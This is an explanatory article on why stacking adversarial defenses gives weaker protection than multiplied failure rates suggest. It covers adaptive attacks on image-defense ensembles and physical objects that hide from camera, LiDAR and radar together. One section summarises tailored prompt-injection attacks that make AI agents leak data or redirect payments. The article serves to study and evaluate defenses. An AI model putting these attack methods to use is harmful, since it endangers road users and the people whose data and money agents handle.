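The same reasoning works for any number of layers. If the layers fail independently once the attack is fixed, multiplying their worst-case failure rates still gives an upper bound on an adaptive attacker's success rate.

Some made-up numbers show how this differs from multiplying averages. Suppose an attacker can choose among three ways of disguising the van:

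| Disguise | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printed pattern | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Absorbent coating | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Odd-shaped panel | 40% | 50% | 20% |

If a tester tries each disguise equally often, the two layers' average miss rates are 45% and 38%, and their product is 17%. The measured joint miss rate is only 9%, so *c* is about 0.5, and the tester may well consider 17% cautious. But an attacker who uses only the panel succeeds 20% of the time. The valid bound is the product of each layer's worst miss rate, 90% times 60%, or 54%. It is loose because no single disguise is the worst for both layers.

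A tester can also lower the average miss rates without changing the car. Adding 97 weak disguises that both layers always catch brings the averages down to 1.35% and 1.15%, and their product to 0.016%, but the panel still works 20% of the time.

Assuming that the layers' misses are independent once the attack is fixed is a strong assumption. If wet roads hurt both sensors and the description of the attack leaves out the weather, the misses are correlated again and the bound can fail. Littlewood and Strigini address this by including conditions, such as the amount of network traffic, in the description of each attack. For a car, a layer's worst-case rate must therefore cover the weather, light and traffic that an attacker can wait for, as well as the disguises.

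### Why measured rates don't belong in the bound

A test with random noise measures a layer's average failure rate, but the bound depends on the maximum. A test with a static attack measures the failure rate for that attack alone, which may be lower than the maximum. Since all of these measured rates may be too low, their product is not an upper bound on the stack's failure rate.

Measured attack success rates can be far too low. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) re-tested four systems that try to detect attacked images. The original tests had found attack success rates between 2% and 13%. A better search raised them to between 83% and 100%, with the same limit on how much the image could change. Two of the systems had originally shown rates of 2% and 3%. If they had been layers of one stack,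 multiplying those figures would have given a joint rate of 0.06%. With the corrected rates of 100% and 98.8%, the joint rate could be as high as 98.8%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an asymmetry between attackers and defenders. An attacker has to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Even a clever attack that fails doesn't put an upper bound on the worst-case attack success rate, which requires a mathematical proof.

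Even true worst-case rates can be uninformative here. A neural network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so an attacker with exact control over the input either always defeats it or never does. If each layer has some input that always defeats it, the bound is 1 × 1 = 1, which rules nothing out. The bound is 1 both for the layers at 90° in the earlier table, where a joint attack needs a perturbation of size 1.41, and for the layers at 180°, where no joint attack exists. The bound is informative only when even the best attack on a layer sometimes fails. If ten layers each independently stopped even the best attack half the time, one attack in 1,024 would get through.

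### Trying again

A success rate of one in a thousand sounds safe, but attackers don't have to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in a thousand attempts and about 95% in three thousand. Every automated car that passes a disguised van parked on a busy road gives the attacker another attempt, with no further effort.

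The formula overstates the danger if the attempts are copies of each other, because a thousand passes with the same software, pattern and lighting may amount to one attempt. If the attacker learns from each failure and adjusts the pattern, the formula understates the danger. An attacker who owns a car of the same make can also practise on it privately, so the defender never sees the failures.

The risk of being caught limits an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and, separately, a 1% chance of getting the attacker caught and stopped. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%, even with unlimited attempts. A monitor that never blocks an attack but often reports one can therefore be more useful than another detector, as long as somebody acts on the reports and the attacker can't practise elsewhere.

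### One loss for several layers

A joint failure that occurs once in 10²⁰ trials is too rare to find by random trial, so researchers calculate one. They define a *loss*, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal, and compute its *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. The standard method, projected gradient descent, changes the input slightly to lower the loss, brings it back within the budget if necessary, and repeats these steps up to thousands of times.

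The simplest way to attack several layers at once is to minimize a weighted sum of their losses, where λ sets how much one layer counts relative to another. In the worked example, an attacker with a budget of 1.5 would minimize −(*x*₁ + λ*x*₂). With λ at 1, the search ends at (1.06, 1.06), which defeats both layers. With λ at 2, it ends at (0.67, 1.34), which is more than enough to defeat the LiDAR layer but doesn't defeat the camera layer. The search produces a joint attack only when λ is between about 0.89 and 1.12. With a budget of 1.42, a joint attack still exists, but the search finds one only when λ is between 0.992 and 1.008.

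Bryniarski and colleagues call the λ = 2 outcome *perturbation waste*, because the attack uses up its perturbation budget on a layer it has already beaten. They point out that nobody knows the right λ in advance, and that it may change during the search. Weighting is harder still when the losses differ in scale. According to *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023), a summed loss works tolerably for image classifiers because their losses are similar in size. For models that label or locate things across a whole image, the largest loss dominates and the attack does little to fool the other models. The paper's method rescales the weights so that every model counts, then adjusts them further according to how the victim's model responds.

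Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, minimize the largest loss instead of the sum, which means working on the layer that best resists the attack. Always targeting the largest loss makes the search jump from one model to another, so they give each model a weight, gradually shift the weights towards the model with the largest loss, and add a penalty that keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. Each round takes one step to improve the attack and one to adjust the weights.

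Wang and colleagues tested this method on four networks that read handwritten digits, and it fooled all four at once on 90.16% of images. The same kind of search with equal weights fooled the same four networks on 48.17%. A tester who used only the averaged loss would therefore have reported about half the joint failure rate that Wang and colleagues found. Even 90% is only a lower limit, because a better search might fool all four networks on more images.

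### When the gradients conflict

Both approaches work poorly when a step that helps against one layer hurts against another. In the 120° case, a push of length 1 straight toward the camera layer's failure set moves the input 0.5 farther from the LiDAR layer's failure set. The next push, toward the LiDAR layer's failure set, undoes half of the progress against the camera layer. In the detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues studied, the two gradients often pointed in nearly opposite directions, so the search steps kept cancelling each other.

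They propose two remedies for a classifier protected by a detector. *Selective* gradient descent checks at every step whether the classifier already gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. If it doesn't, the step targets only the classifier, and if it does, the step targets only the detector, so no step is wasted on a goal the attack has already reached. *Orthogonal* gradient descent makes the same choice but first subtracts the part of the step that lies along the other component's gradient. The remaining step is at right angles to that gradient, so if it is small enough, it leaves the other component's loss nearly unchanged. In the 120° case, the corrected step still makes 87% of the direct step's progress against the camera layer and does not set back the attack on the LiDAR layer.

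Neither the selective nor the orthogonal version is always better. Against one detector, the selective version succeeded on 83% of images and the orthogonal one on 37%. Against another, which the researchers had set to flag half of all normal images, the selective version succeeded on 51% and the orthogonal one on 93%. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly, since a different defense may need a different search.

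*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) extends orthogonal projection from pixels to painted camouflage for three-dimensional objects, meant to fool several dissimilar models. Conflicts between models are often local, so the changes that fool them may be compatible on one part of the surface and conflict on another. The method separates the shared directions of change from the conflicting ones and gives more weight to the models that are harder to fool.

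Projection also has limits. *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026), a paper on altering images so that several different image generators cannot exploit them, argues that when models differ deeply, reconciling their gradients pixel by pixel takes extra computation and tends to produce a poor compromise. If a camera network and a LiDAR network differ that deeply, a gradient search might miss a joint attack that exists. A defender could easily mistake that failure for the 180° case.

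### Stages without a usable gradient

A vehicle's stack also contains steps that an attacker cannot differentiate directly. The overlap check between camera and LiDAR boxes either passes or fails, a voter either excludes a model or keeps it, and the brakes either engage or stay off. Tiny changes to the input usually leave these outputs unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to adjust the input.

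Athalye and colleagues found that many image defenses had resisted attack for this reason, not because they were robust. Their method, *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation*, runs the real system forwards, including its hard thresholds. When it computes the gradient, it replaces any step that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the step only cleans up the image a little, the substitute can simply return the image unchanged. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong and the search needs more steps, but it usually succeeds. Using the substitute in the forward pass as well worked much worse, or failed completely, because the search was then attacking a different system from the real one.

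Some defenses randomly resize or shift an image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random transformation is wrong for the next. An attacker can handle this with *Expectation over Transformation*, which computes the gradient for many transformations and follows the average. The attacker needs to know how the defense generates the transformations, but not which one it will use. An attacker can treat variation in viewing angle and lighting on a road the same way, looking for one pattern that works across most of it.

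A search can still miss attacks that would work, and the defender then sees a low attack success rate. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of a failed search. One large step may work better than many small ones, an attacker without access to the model's parameters may do better than one with access, and random sampling may find failures that the gradient search missed. Success may also fail to rise as larger changes to the input are allowed, or stay below 100% when the changes are unlimited. If a joint test shows any of these symptoms, its low success rate reflects a weak search.

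### Choosing the right target

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that many published tests used a loss that didn't represent a successful attack. Even minimizing it perfectly could have produced an input that the defense handled correctly. A loss that only counts missing camera boxes has this flaw if the attacker's goal is a late stop, because the tracker can fill in the missing boxes.

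They advise attacking the whole defense when possible and keeping the attack simple. Complicated defenses often depend on one or two components, and an attack aimed only at those can be stronger than one that also tries to defeat the rest. In a vehicle, an attacker can choose which layers to target based on the rule that combines them. If both sensors must confirm an object, fooling the camera alone is enough to hide it.

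When several scores feed one decision, an attacker generally does better by targeting the combined score. In a separate test of the two-score system from *A Few Large Shifts*, this time with more false alarms allowed, an attack on the combined score left the system working on 68.5% of images, compared with 72% and 73% for attacks on one score alone. The gap is small, but a tester who attacks only one component will overestimate how well the stack holds up.

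Attackers can do all of this without access to gradients if they have enough access to the outputs. If the system reveals confidence scores, the attacker can change the input slightly, see whether the scores rise or fall, and estimate the gradient from many such trials. Other methods need only the final decision. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) combines score-based search with the worst-model loss. This method does considerably better against the most resistant target than a search that minimizes the average loss. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes preferred gradient-free methods even with full access to the model, because they work when the loss is hard to differentiate. These methods need many queries, which is a serious obstacle for an attacker who has to drive past a real car each time, but a minor one for an attacker with a copy of the software.

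In 2020, the skill required was also an obstacle. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defense. That is no longer entirely true. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can break published image defenses from their code. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses without human help, and 87% of those written as exercises. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against most of 12 defenses whose original tests had found rates near zero, and in *Claudini* (2026) AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. A threat model that assumes attackers lack the expertise to combine several layers into one search is therefore weaker than it was in 2020.

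## What happened when researchers attacked stacks of image defenses?

By 2017, researchers had published many defenses against adversarial examples, and others had broken many of them one at a time. Several weak defenses might still be strong together. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, using three stacks that protect image classifiers, which are networks that give a whole picture one label. They found that combining weak defenses did not produce a strong one.

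The researchers assumed an adaptive attacker with white-box access to the classifier and every defense. They used images from two standard datasets. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. From each dataset, they drew 100 test images at random and dropped any that the classifier already got wrong.

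The attacks had no fixed limit on how much they could change an image. They searched for the smallest change that worked, so the main result is the size of that change, which He and colleagues call the *distortion*. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Turning one pixel from black to white is a distortion of 1, and turning four is a distortion of 2.

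### Feature squeezing

The first stack, feature squeezing, simplifies an image in two ways. One method reduces the number of brightness levels, which erases small changes to many pixels. The other replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which erases large changes to a few pixels. Xu, Evans and Qi designed the stack so that each method would cover the other's weaknesses. Their detector runs the classifier on the original image and both simplified versions, and rejects the image if any two of the three sets of label probabilities differ by more than a threshold. On a test set in which half the images carried static attacks, the detector was right 99.74% of the time, so it missed at most about 0.5% of the attacks.

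He and colleagues first attacked the two methods separately. Reducing MNIST images to pure black and white raised the average distortion the attacker needed from 1.38 to 3.86. The median filter hardly helped, and the largest one lowered the distortion to 0.61. They then attacked the whole detector. Reducing the brightness levels leaves no usable gradient, so the search took its gradient from the original and smoothed images and used the black-and-white image only to check whether the attack had worked. It succeeded on every image, with an average distortion of 4.76, which is 23% more than the attacker needed against the black-and-white reduction alone.

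On CIFAR-10, the attack again succeeded on every image, but the stack was easier to beat than one of its parts. The average distortion was 0.945 for reduced brightness levels alone and 0.601 for the whole detector. This was possible because the two attacks had different goals. An image had to get a wrong label after simplification to beat the single method, whereas beating the detector required a wrong label before simplification and three sets of probabilities that stayed close together. An image near the border between two labels can meet the detector's conditions with less distortion. The search against the single method also had no gradient for the simplification step and relied on repeated random starts, so an attacker may need less distortion than 0.945.

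Lowering the detector's threshold would not obviously have helped on CIFAR-10, because the attacked images had a lower average suspicion score (0.168) than unaltered photographs (0.225).

### Specialists and a generalist

Abbasi and Gagné's defense uses 21 networks to read ten digits. One, the generalist, is trained on all ten. Each digit also has a pair of specialists, one trained on the digits that attacks most often confuse with it and the other on the rest. Each digit is in exactly one of the two groups in each pair, so ten specialists can vote for it. The system assigns full confidence to a label only if the generalist and all ten of those specialists agree. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, and it can reject images with low-confidence votes. The design assumes that an attacker cannot fool all of these networks at once.

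Warren He and colleagues picked a random wrong digit for each MNIST image and minimized the sum of the losses of the eleven networks that could vote for it. On every image, all eleven voted for the wrong digit. The average distortion was 2.50, or 1.81 times that for a single classifier. If the eleven networks had been equally hard to fool and each had needed its own separate direction of attack, as in the previous section's example, the attacker would have needed √11, or about 3.3, times the distortion for one. The attacks were easiest on the 33 images where the true digit is commonly mistaken for the chosen wrong one, with an average distortion of only 1.86, even though the specialists were supposed to catch these errors.

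### Three detectors merged into one classifier

The third stack combined three detectors that weren't designed to work together. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell attacked images from normal ones. Metzen and colleagues trained a similar network, but theirs reads the classifier's internal layers. Feinman and colleagues' detector estimates how unusual the values in the classifier's last hidden layer are. The stack rejected an image if any detector flagged it.

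To attack the classifier and the detectors together, He and colleagues merged them into one larger classifier with an extra label, "adversarial". Each detector gives a score that is positive if it flags the image. Let *D* be the highest of the three scores, so that *D* is positive if at least one detector objects. The merged classifier keeps the original scores for the ten ordinary labels and calculates the score of the extra label as

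(*D* + 1) × (the highest ordinary score)

If the highest ordinary score is 8 and *D* is 0.5, the extra "adversarial" label scores 12 and wins. If *D* is −0.25, the extra label scores 6 and the ordinary label wins. An image that gets any other wrong label has therefore fooled the classifier and escaped all three detectors. The attacker can use a standard attack on a single classifier instead of balancing four separate losses.

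On CIFAR-10, the distortion required for a successful attack rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three. That was only slightly higher than with the strongest detector alone.

| Stack | Images | No defense | Strongest part alone | Whole stack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists and generalist | MNIST | 1.38 | not tested | 2.50 |
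| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | slightly below 0.18 | 0.18 |

Every stack in the table took more distortion to fool than an undefended classifier, so the defenses had some effect. An attacker limited to a distortion of 2 on MNIST would probably fool an undefended classifier on most images, but one protected by feature squeezing on only a few. Whether the extra distortion matters depends on whether a person would notice it. A distortion of 0.18, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by less than one of the 255 steps of brightness, which nobody would see. A distortion of 4.76 on MNIST is equivalent to turning about 23 of the 784 pixels from black to white. That change is visible, although He and colleagues call it very small.

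### What the transfer rates say about independence

He and colleagues suspected that the detectors added so little because an attack on one often works on the others. They built attacks against each detector separately and counted how often these also fooled the other two:

| Attack built against | Also fools Gong's | Also fools Metzen's | Also fools Feinman's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
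| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector added almost nothing to the other two, because it missed more than nine in ten of the attacks that beat either of them. An attacker who knew only about Metzen's detector would have beaten all three on 43% to 51% of images.

The table isn't enough to measure how far the detectors are from independence. Each entry is a conditional failure rate, and calculating the dependence factor *c* also requires the detector's ordinary failure rate on similar attacks. For example, the 18% in the table for Metzen's detector is what independence predicts if the detector normally misses 18% of such attacks, but nine times the predicted rate if it normally misses 2%. The rows also describe three different sets of attacks, so they can't be combined into a single joint failure rate.

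Even a low transfer rate between detectors would not have protected the stack. Images made to fool Feinman's detector rarely fooled Metzen's, but the merged attack produced images that fooled both.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) gives a clearer example. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three networks whose designers had trained them to have different weaknesses. Each network withstood about 87% of the attacks built against the others. For each image, they used one of the three networks, chosen at random. Under their attack on all three networks together, accuracy was 14.9%. It would have been close to two thirds if each altered image could fool only one network, because the other two would still have been right.

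### Stacks that had already passed an adaptive test

After 2017, defenders began to test against adaptive attackers, but often not well enough. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defenses from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, though nearly all had been published with an adaptive test. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results. Three of the defenses were ensembles of networks, which the researchers chose because they seemed the strongest of their kind. All the results are for CIFAR-10 and give the *robust accuracy*, the share of images that the system still labels correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to a stated limit.

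In the first ensemble, each network answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the pattern of answers identifies the label even if a few are wrong. Its designers reported 57% robust accuracy, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to under 5%. One warning sign was that the original test found nearly 40% accuracy even when every pixel could change by half the full range. Changes that large can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so the attack must have been failing. It failed because a series of numerically unstable steps in the code spoiled the gradient.

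The second ensemble trained its networks to disagree about which wrong labels were likely. Its robust accuracy fell from 48% to zero, and most of the drop came from running the original attack with different settings. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, running 250 steps instead of 10 lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different search method eliminated the remaining 7%. The third ensemble took a majority vote among three networks that calculate with different numerical precision. Its robust accuracy fell to 1.5% when the attack targeted the average of the networks' outputs.

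Another of the thirteen defenses had a separate detector for each label. Its designers had attacked all the detectors at once, although only the detector for the predicted label could reject an image. Tramèr and colleagues attacked only that detector and the classifier, and robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

*Adversarial training*, which trains a network on attacked images, is among the few defenses that have held up. Several designers added their own method to it and reported an improvement, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. The added method had weakened the attacks used in training, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

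Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same with two networks. The defense they re-tested pairs an adversarially trained network with a second network trained on attacks against the first. It picks one at random for each image, so the attacker doesn't know which one to fool. On CIFAR-10, the first network alone had a robust accuracy of 45.7%, and the pair scored 61.1% under the usual adaptive attack. That attack follows the gradient of the average loss, which can point between the directions that would fool each network and use up the permitted change to the image without fooling either. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack works on one network at a time and keeps a change only if the average accuracy does not rise. It reduced the pair's accuracy to 40.7%, below that of the first network alone. The pair also did worse than the single network in every other combination of network type, dataset and distance measure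 in their main comparisons. The defense worked best when it was set to use the first network every time.

A more recent stack, "Ensemble everything everywhere", works inside a single network. It makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several internal layers, and combines them with a rule that keeps a few overconfident layers from determining the result. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the designers' code. Under a standard set of automated attacks, its robust accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels. Their own attack reduced these figures to 11% and 14%.

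The most useful step was to replace the combining rule with a plain average, attack that simplified version, and use the resulting images against the real system. On CIFAR-10, this alone lowered robust accuracy from 54% to 33%. Averaging the gradient over the random noise and running longer searches accounted for the rest of the drop.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper reported even lower accuracies because a bug let the attack change pixels by ten times the permitted amount. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, discovered the bug. The corrected figures still show that the defense is far weaker than its original test suggested. The bug also shows that attack results need checking, and Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

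### The case that many diverse defenses can be strong

Meng, Su and colleagues at the University of South Carolina replied directly to He and colleagues' subtitle with a paper titled *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*. They argued that the earlier stacks failed because they had too few defenses of too few kinds. A later version of the paper, *ATHENA* (2020), describes a system in which each weak defense is a network trained on images altered by one transformation, such as rotation, compression or blurring. The system combines 72 of these networks for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100 by voting or averaging.

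Meng and colleagues tested it against four kinds of attacker:

- The zero-knowledge attacker is a static attacker who builds attacks against the undefended network. Here ATHENA did very well. It beat adversarial training in most of the CIFAR-100 tests, and adding more kinds of transformation generally lowered its error rate.
- The black-box attacker can query the system and train an imitation of it. ATHENA reduced the transfer of attacks from the imitation by about a quarter on average, compared with an undefended network.
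- The gray-box attacker knows some of the networks, and attacks succeeded more often as that number grew.
- The white-box attacker fooled the 22-network vote on 7.4% of CIFAR-100 images with a small permitted change. With the largest, where the change could be up to 27.5% of the size of the image itself (both measured as distortion), it succeeded on 71.8% and fooled 18 of the 22 networks on average.

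Only the white-box test on all 22 networks comes close to addressing He and colleagues' findings, and its attack was weak. The attack repeatedly picked one network, used a single gradient step to calculate a change, and added that change to the image, until it had fooled enough networks or run out of budget. He and colleagues had warned that single-step attacks can fail where iterative ones succeed. Changes calculated for different networks can also conflict, which wastes budget. The 7.4% is therefore only a lower limit on what a white-box attacker could achieve.

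Meng and colleagues also point out that the strongest attacks took 34 seconds per image, 170 times longer than a zero-knowledge attack, and were easy to detect. The time would matter to someone attacking a stream of images, but not to someone preparing one printed pattern for a van. The detector they added caught 89.8% of the white-box attacks on MNIST, but the attack made no attempt to avoid it. It was also based on Feinman's code for a detector that He and colleagues had already beaten.

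In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020), Liao, Fang and colleagues tested the same design with better attacks. They separated transformations an attacker can undo, such as rotations and flips, from those that lose information, such as blurring and compression. Among networks trained on reversible transformations, an attack on one transferred to another 59.7% of the time on average. Attacking just one of these networks cut the ensemble's accuracy to 32.6% on average. When the researchers combined the changes calculated for all the networks, attack methods that had done little damage through a single network became effective, and one cut accuracy to about 20%.

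Ensembles built on irreversible transformations did better, keeping around 50% accuracy. Adding more networks made little difference, which contradicts the central idea of ATHENA. The benefit seemed to come from the transformations themselves, and it may be overstated because Liao and colleagues attacked the irreversible ensembles only by transfer. The methods Athalye and colleagues developed for steps without a usable gradient might have lowered accuracy further.

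Some combinations do raise measured robustness. *Landseer* (2026), a study of how machine-learning defenses interact, found that using robustness techniques both during and after training worked significantly better than using them at only one stage. This result supports stacking only if the attacks were designed for the combination, since ATHENA also looked excellent against attacks that didn't take it into account.

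### How much of this carries over to a car

Most of these results come from tests on tiny pictures. Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments also included ImageNet, a collection of larger everyday photographs, and the random pair did worse than the single network there too. But all of these systems only had to label a picture, not locate a van in a moving scene.

The attackers could also set every pixel value exactly. No printer could reproduce changes smaller than one step of brightness, and no camera would record them reliably from 80 metres away. Liao and colleagues cite experiments in which photographing attacked images cut the success rate from nearly 100% to almost zero, but He and colleagues cite work in which attacks still worked after being photographed. An attack on a real van would need larger changes, and the extra distortion needed to beat a stack might make the pattern too conspicuous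 or impossible to print.

The layers in these stacks also received the same image, so a single set of pixel changes reached all of them. In a car, paint that fools the camera may leave the LiDAR's measurements unchanged. The image experiments are therefore much more informative about adding a second network or an attack detector that uses the same camera than about adding a different sensor.

### Stacked defenses for AI agents

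The difference between static and adaptive tests also appears outside image defenses. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured it for AI agents that read outside text, such as documents and messages, and then act on a user's behalf. An attacker can hide instructions in that text to make the agent leak data or redirect a payment.

They combined 13 defenses into stacks of up to four. Some mark or clean the incoming text, one limits which tools the agent can use, and one checks each action before the agent takes it. They first ran the same attacks against every stack, with 240 runs each, and then wrote attacks for three complete stacks, with 100 runs each. They also ran these tailored attacks on an agent with no defenses:

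| Stack | Fixed attacks | Tailored attacks | Tailored attacks, no defenses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text markers and tool limits | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
| Action checks and text cleaning | 0.0% | 11% | 44% |
| Four defenses (text markers, two cleaners and action checks) | 0.0% | 8% | 14% |

The stacks helped against tailored attacks, and the second one reduced their success rate to a quarter. But testing the first stack only with fixed attacks would have underestimated the risk by a factor of at least 20. With 100 runs, a measured rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, so we cannot rank the three stacks from the table. It shows no sign that four defenses protected better than two.

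The four-defense stack's perfect score against fixed attacks was also partly a side effect of leaving the agent unable to do most tasks. With the stack in place, the agent completed only 5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 80% without defenses. Chen and colleagues also had a language model search for attacks automatically, giving it at most five attempts per task and showing it the results of earlier attempts. It broke each of the three stacks on one of the eight or ten tasks it tried.

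## Can one attack fool camera, LiDAR and radar together?

Unlike the layers in the image experiments, a car's sensors measure different things, and many engineers expect this to protect the car. As Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, this expectation assumes that an attacker does not or cannot fool every sensor at once, so at least one remains correct and the fusion software can rely on it.

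Combining sensors protects a car only if at least one sensor has correct data and the fusion method lets that data determine the result. Some researchers have built single objects that every sensor misses. Others have fooled one sensor and found that the fused result was still wrong, despite correct data from the rest.

### Why shape reaches both camera and LiDAR

An attacker could combine two known attacks, such as stickers for the camera and a laser for the LiDAR, but would have to pay for both and keep them precisely synchronized while the car approaches. Cao and colleagues instead changed the shape of an object in the road, which affects both sensors.

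LiDAR measures where surfaces are, so moving part of a surface moves the points that LiDAR records. The same movement changes the object's outline and how light falls on it, which changes the camera's pixel values. A slightly deformed object can also pass for a worn or damaged one. The 105 people in one survey generally thought an altered object looked as harmless as the original.

A shape that affects both sensors doesn't necessarily defeat both, so the researchers had to search for one that did. They started from a computer model of an ordinary object, calculated what each sensor would record, and adjusted the surface to lower the sum of the camera and LiDAR networks' confidence scores. The rules that fuse the two networks' outputs have no usable gradient, but the search didn't need them, because no rule can detect an object that neither network reports, even a rule that accepts a report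 from either sensor.

LiDAR software often sorts the points into a grid of cells and passes on a summary of each cell, such as how many points it contains. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so this step has no usable gradient. Cao and colleagues replaced the hard boundary with a steep but smooth curve, much as Athalye and colleagues had done for image defenses. Their gradient search then fooled both networks in every scene, while a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates shapes and keeps the best ones, fooled both in only 9% of scenes even though it ran for longer.

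### Hiding an object from two sensors

The researchers tested the attack on two camera networks and two LiDAR networks from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware, giving four camera-LiDAR pairs. For each kind of object, they chose 100 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, in which the pair always detected the unaltered object. They counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the altered object. The success rate was between 91% and 100%, depending on the pair and the object.

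Random deformations of about the same size succeeded in 8% of scenes, so the gap between noise and a directed search also appears with two different sensors. Halving the permitted deformation lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 93%, and halving it again lowered it to 76%. Objects optimized against one pair of networks fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time, so an attacker might not need to know exactly which version of the networks a car runs.

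Simple defenses helped somewhat. Smoothing the sensor data cut the attack's success rate to 66% without making the networks miss ordinary objects, and retraining one camera network on attacked data cut it to 69%. Cao and colleagues did not adapt their attack to the smoothing, and they note that adaptive attacks are known to bypass such defenses.

The researchers got these results by inserting objects into recorded data. To check that a physical object would work, they printed one and drove a LiDAR-equipped car past it. The LiDAR network detected it in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. After losing access to the car, they tested camera and LiDAR together on a miniature road. Both networks missed the altered object at 18 of 20 positions, while an ordinary one was detected at 19. The test shows that the attack can work with a printed object and real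 sensors, but at full scale the object would be only 3 to 3.5 metres away, too close for a car to brake in time.

In a simulator, Apollo drove towards the object at 30 km/h and hit it in all 100 runs, because neither network detected it in any frame of the approach. With an ordinary object, it stopped every time. The runs all used the same object on the same simulated road, with small random differences in timing and trajectory. They show that this particular attack is reliable, but provide little evidence about other objects or roads.

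### Adding radar

Adding radar as a third layer works very well against an attacker who ignores it. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested an older attack designed to hide a vehicle from camera and LiDAR. They used 100 KITTI scenes, with simulated radar data because KITTI has none. The camera network missed the vehicle in 99% of scenes and the LiDAR network in 49%, but the radar detected it every time. The attack would therefore have failed in every scene against a system that keeps any object detected by at least one sensor.

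Zhu and colleagues then designed an attack against all three sensors. A radar reports an object only if the echo is stronger than a threshold, which has to be high enough to ignore reflections from trees and buildings. An attacker therefore only has to deflect enough of the echo away from the receiver for the rest to fall below the threshold. The researchers designed a single kind of object that combines this effect with known ways of disturbing the camera and the LiDAR, and placed such objects in the scene to hide a vehicle. All three sensors missed the vehicle in 94% of the KITTI scenes.

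The physical differences between the sensors made this easier in one respect. An object's colours affect the camera but not LiDAR or radar, and other properties matter much more to one sensor than to the others. The search could first find objects that defeated the LiDAR and were promising against the other sensors, then adjust them for the camera and radar without losing much of its earlier progress. This resembles the 90° case in the earlier example, where a push against one layer neither helps nor hinders a push against the other. Sensors that respond to different properties are less likely to fail together by accident, but they also let an attacker adjust an object against each sensor separately.

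The third sensor also did not clearly make the attack harder. The researchers attacked six more fusion systems, five with two sensors and one with all three, and cut the detection rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The attack on the three-sensor system needed about as many objects, with about the same total area, as the attacks on the others. This comparison is rough because the systems differ in more than their number of sensors, but it does not suggest that each added sensor multiplies the attacker's work.

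Zhu and colleagues also tested the attack on a real car with all three sensors, driving towards a parked vehicle in two locations:

| | Ordinary driving (343 frames) | Under attack (351 frames) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiDAR misses the vehicle | 3% | 96% |
| Camera misses the vehicle | 1% | 93% |
| Radar misses the vehicle | 0% | 100% |
| All three miss the vehicle | not reported | 90% |

If the three sensors failed independently, the chance of all of them missing the vehicle in the same frame would be the product of their ordinary miss rates, which is zero. Even with a radar miss rate of 1%, it would be 3 in a million. Under attack, all three missed the vehicle in nine frames out of ten.

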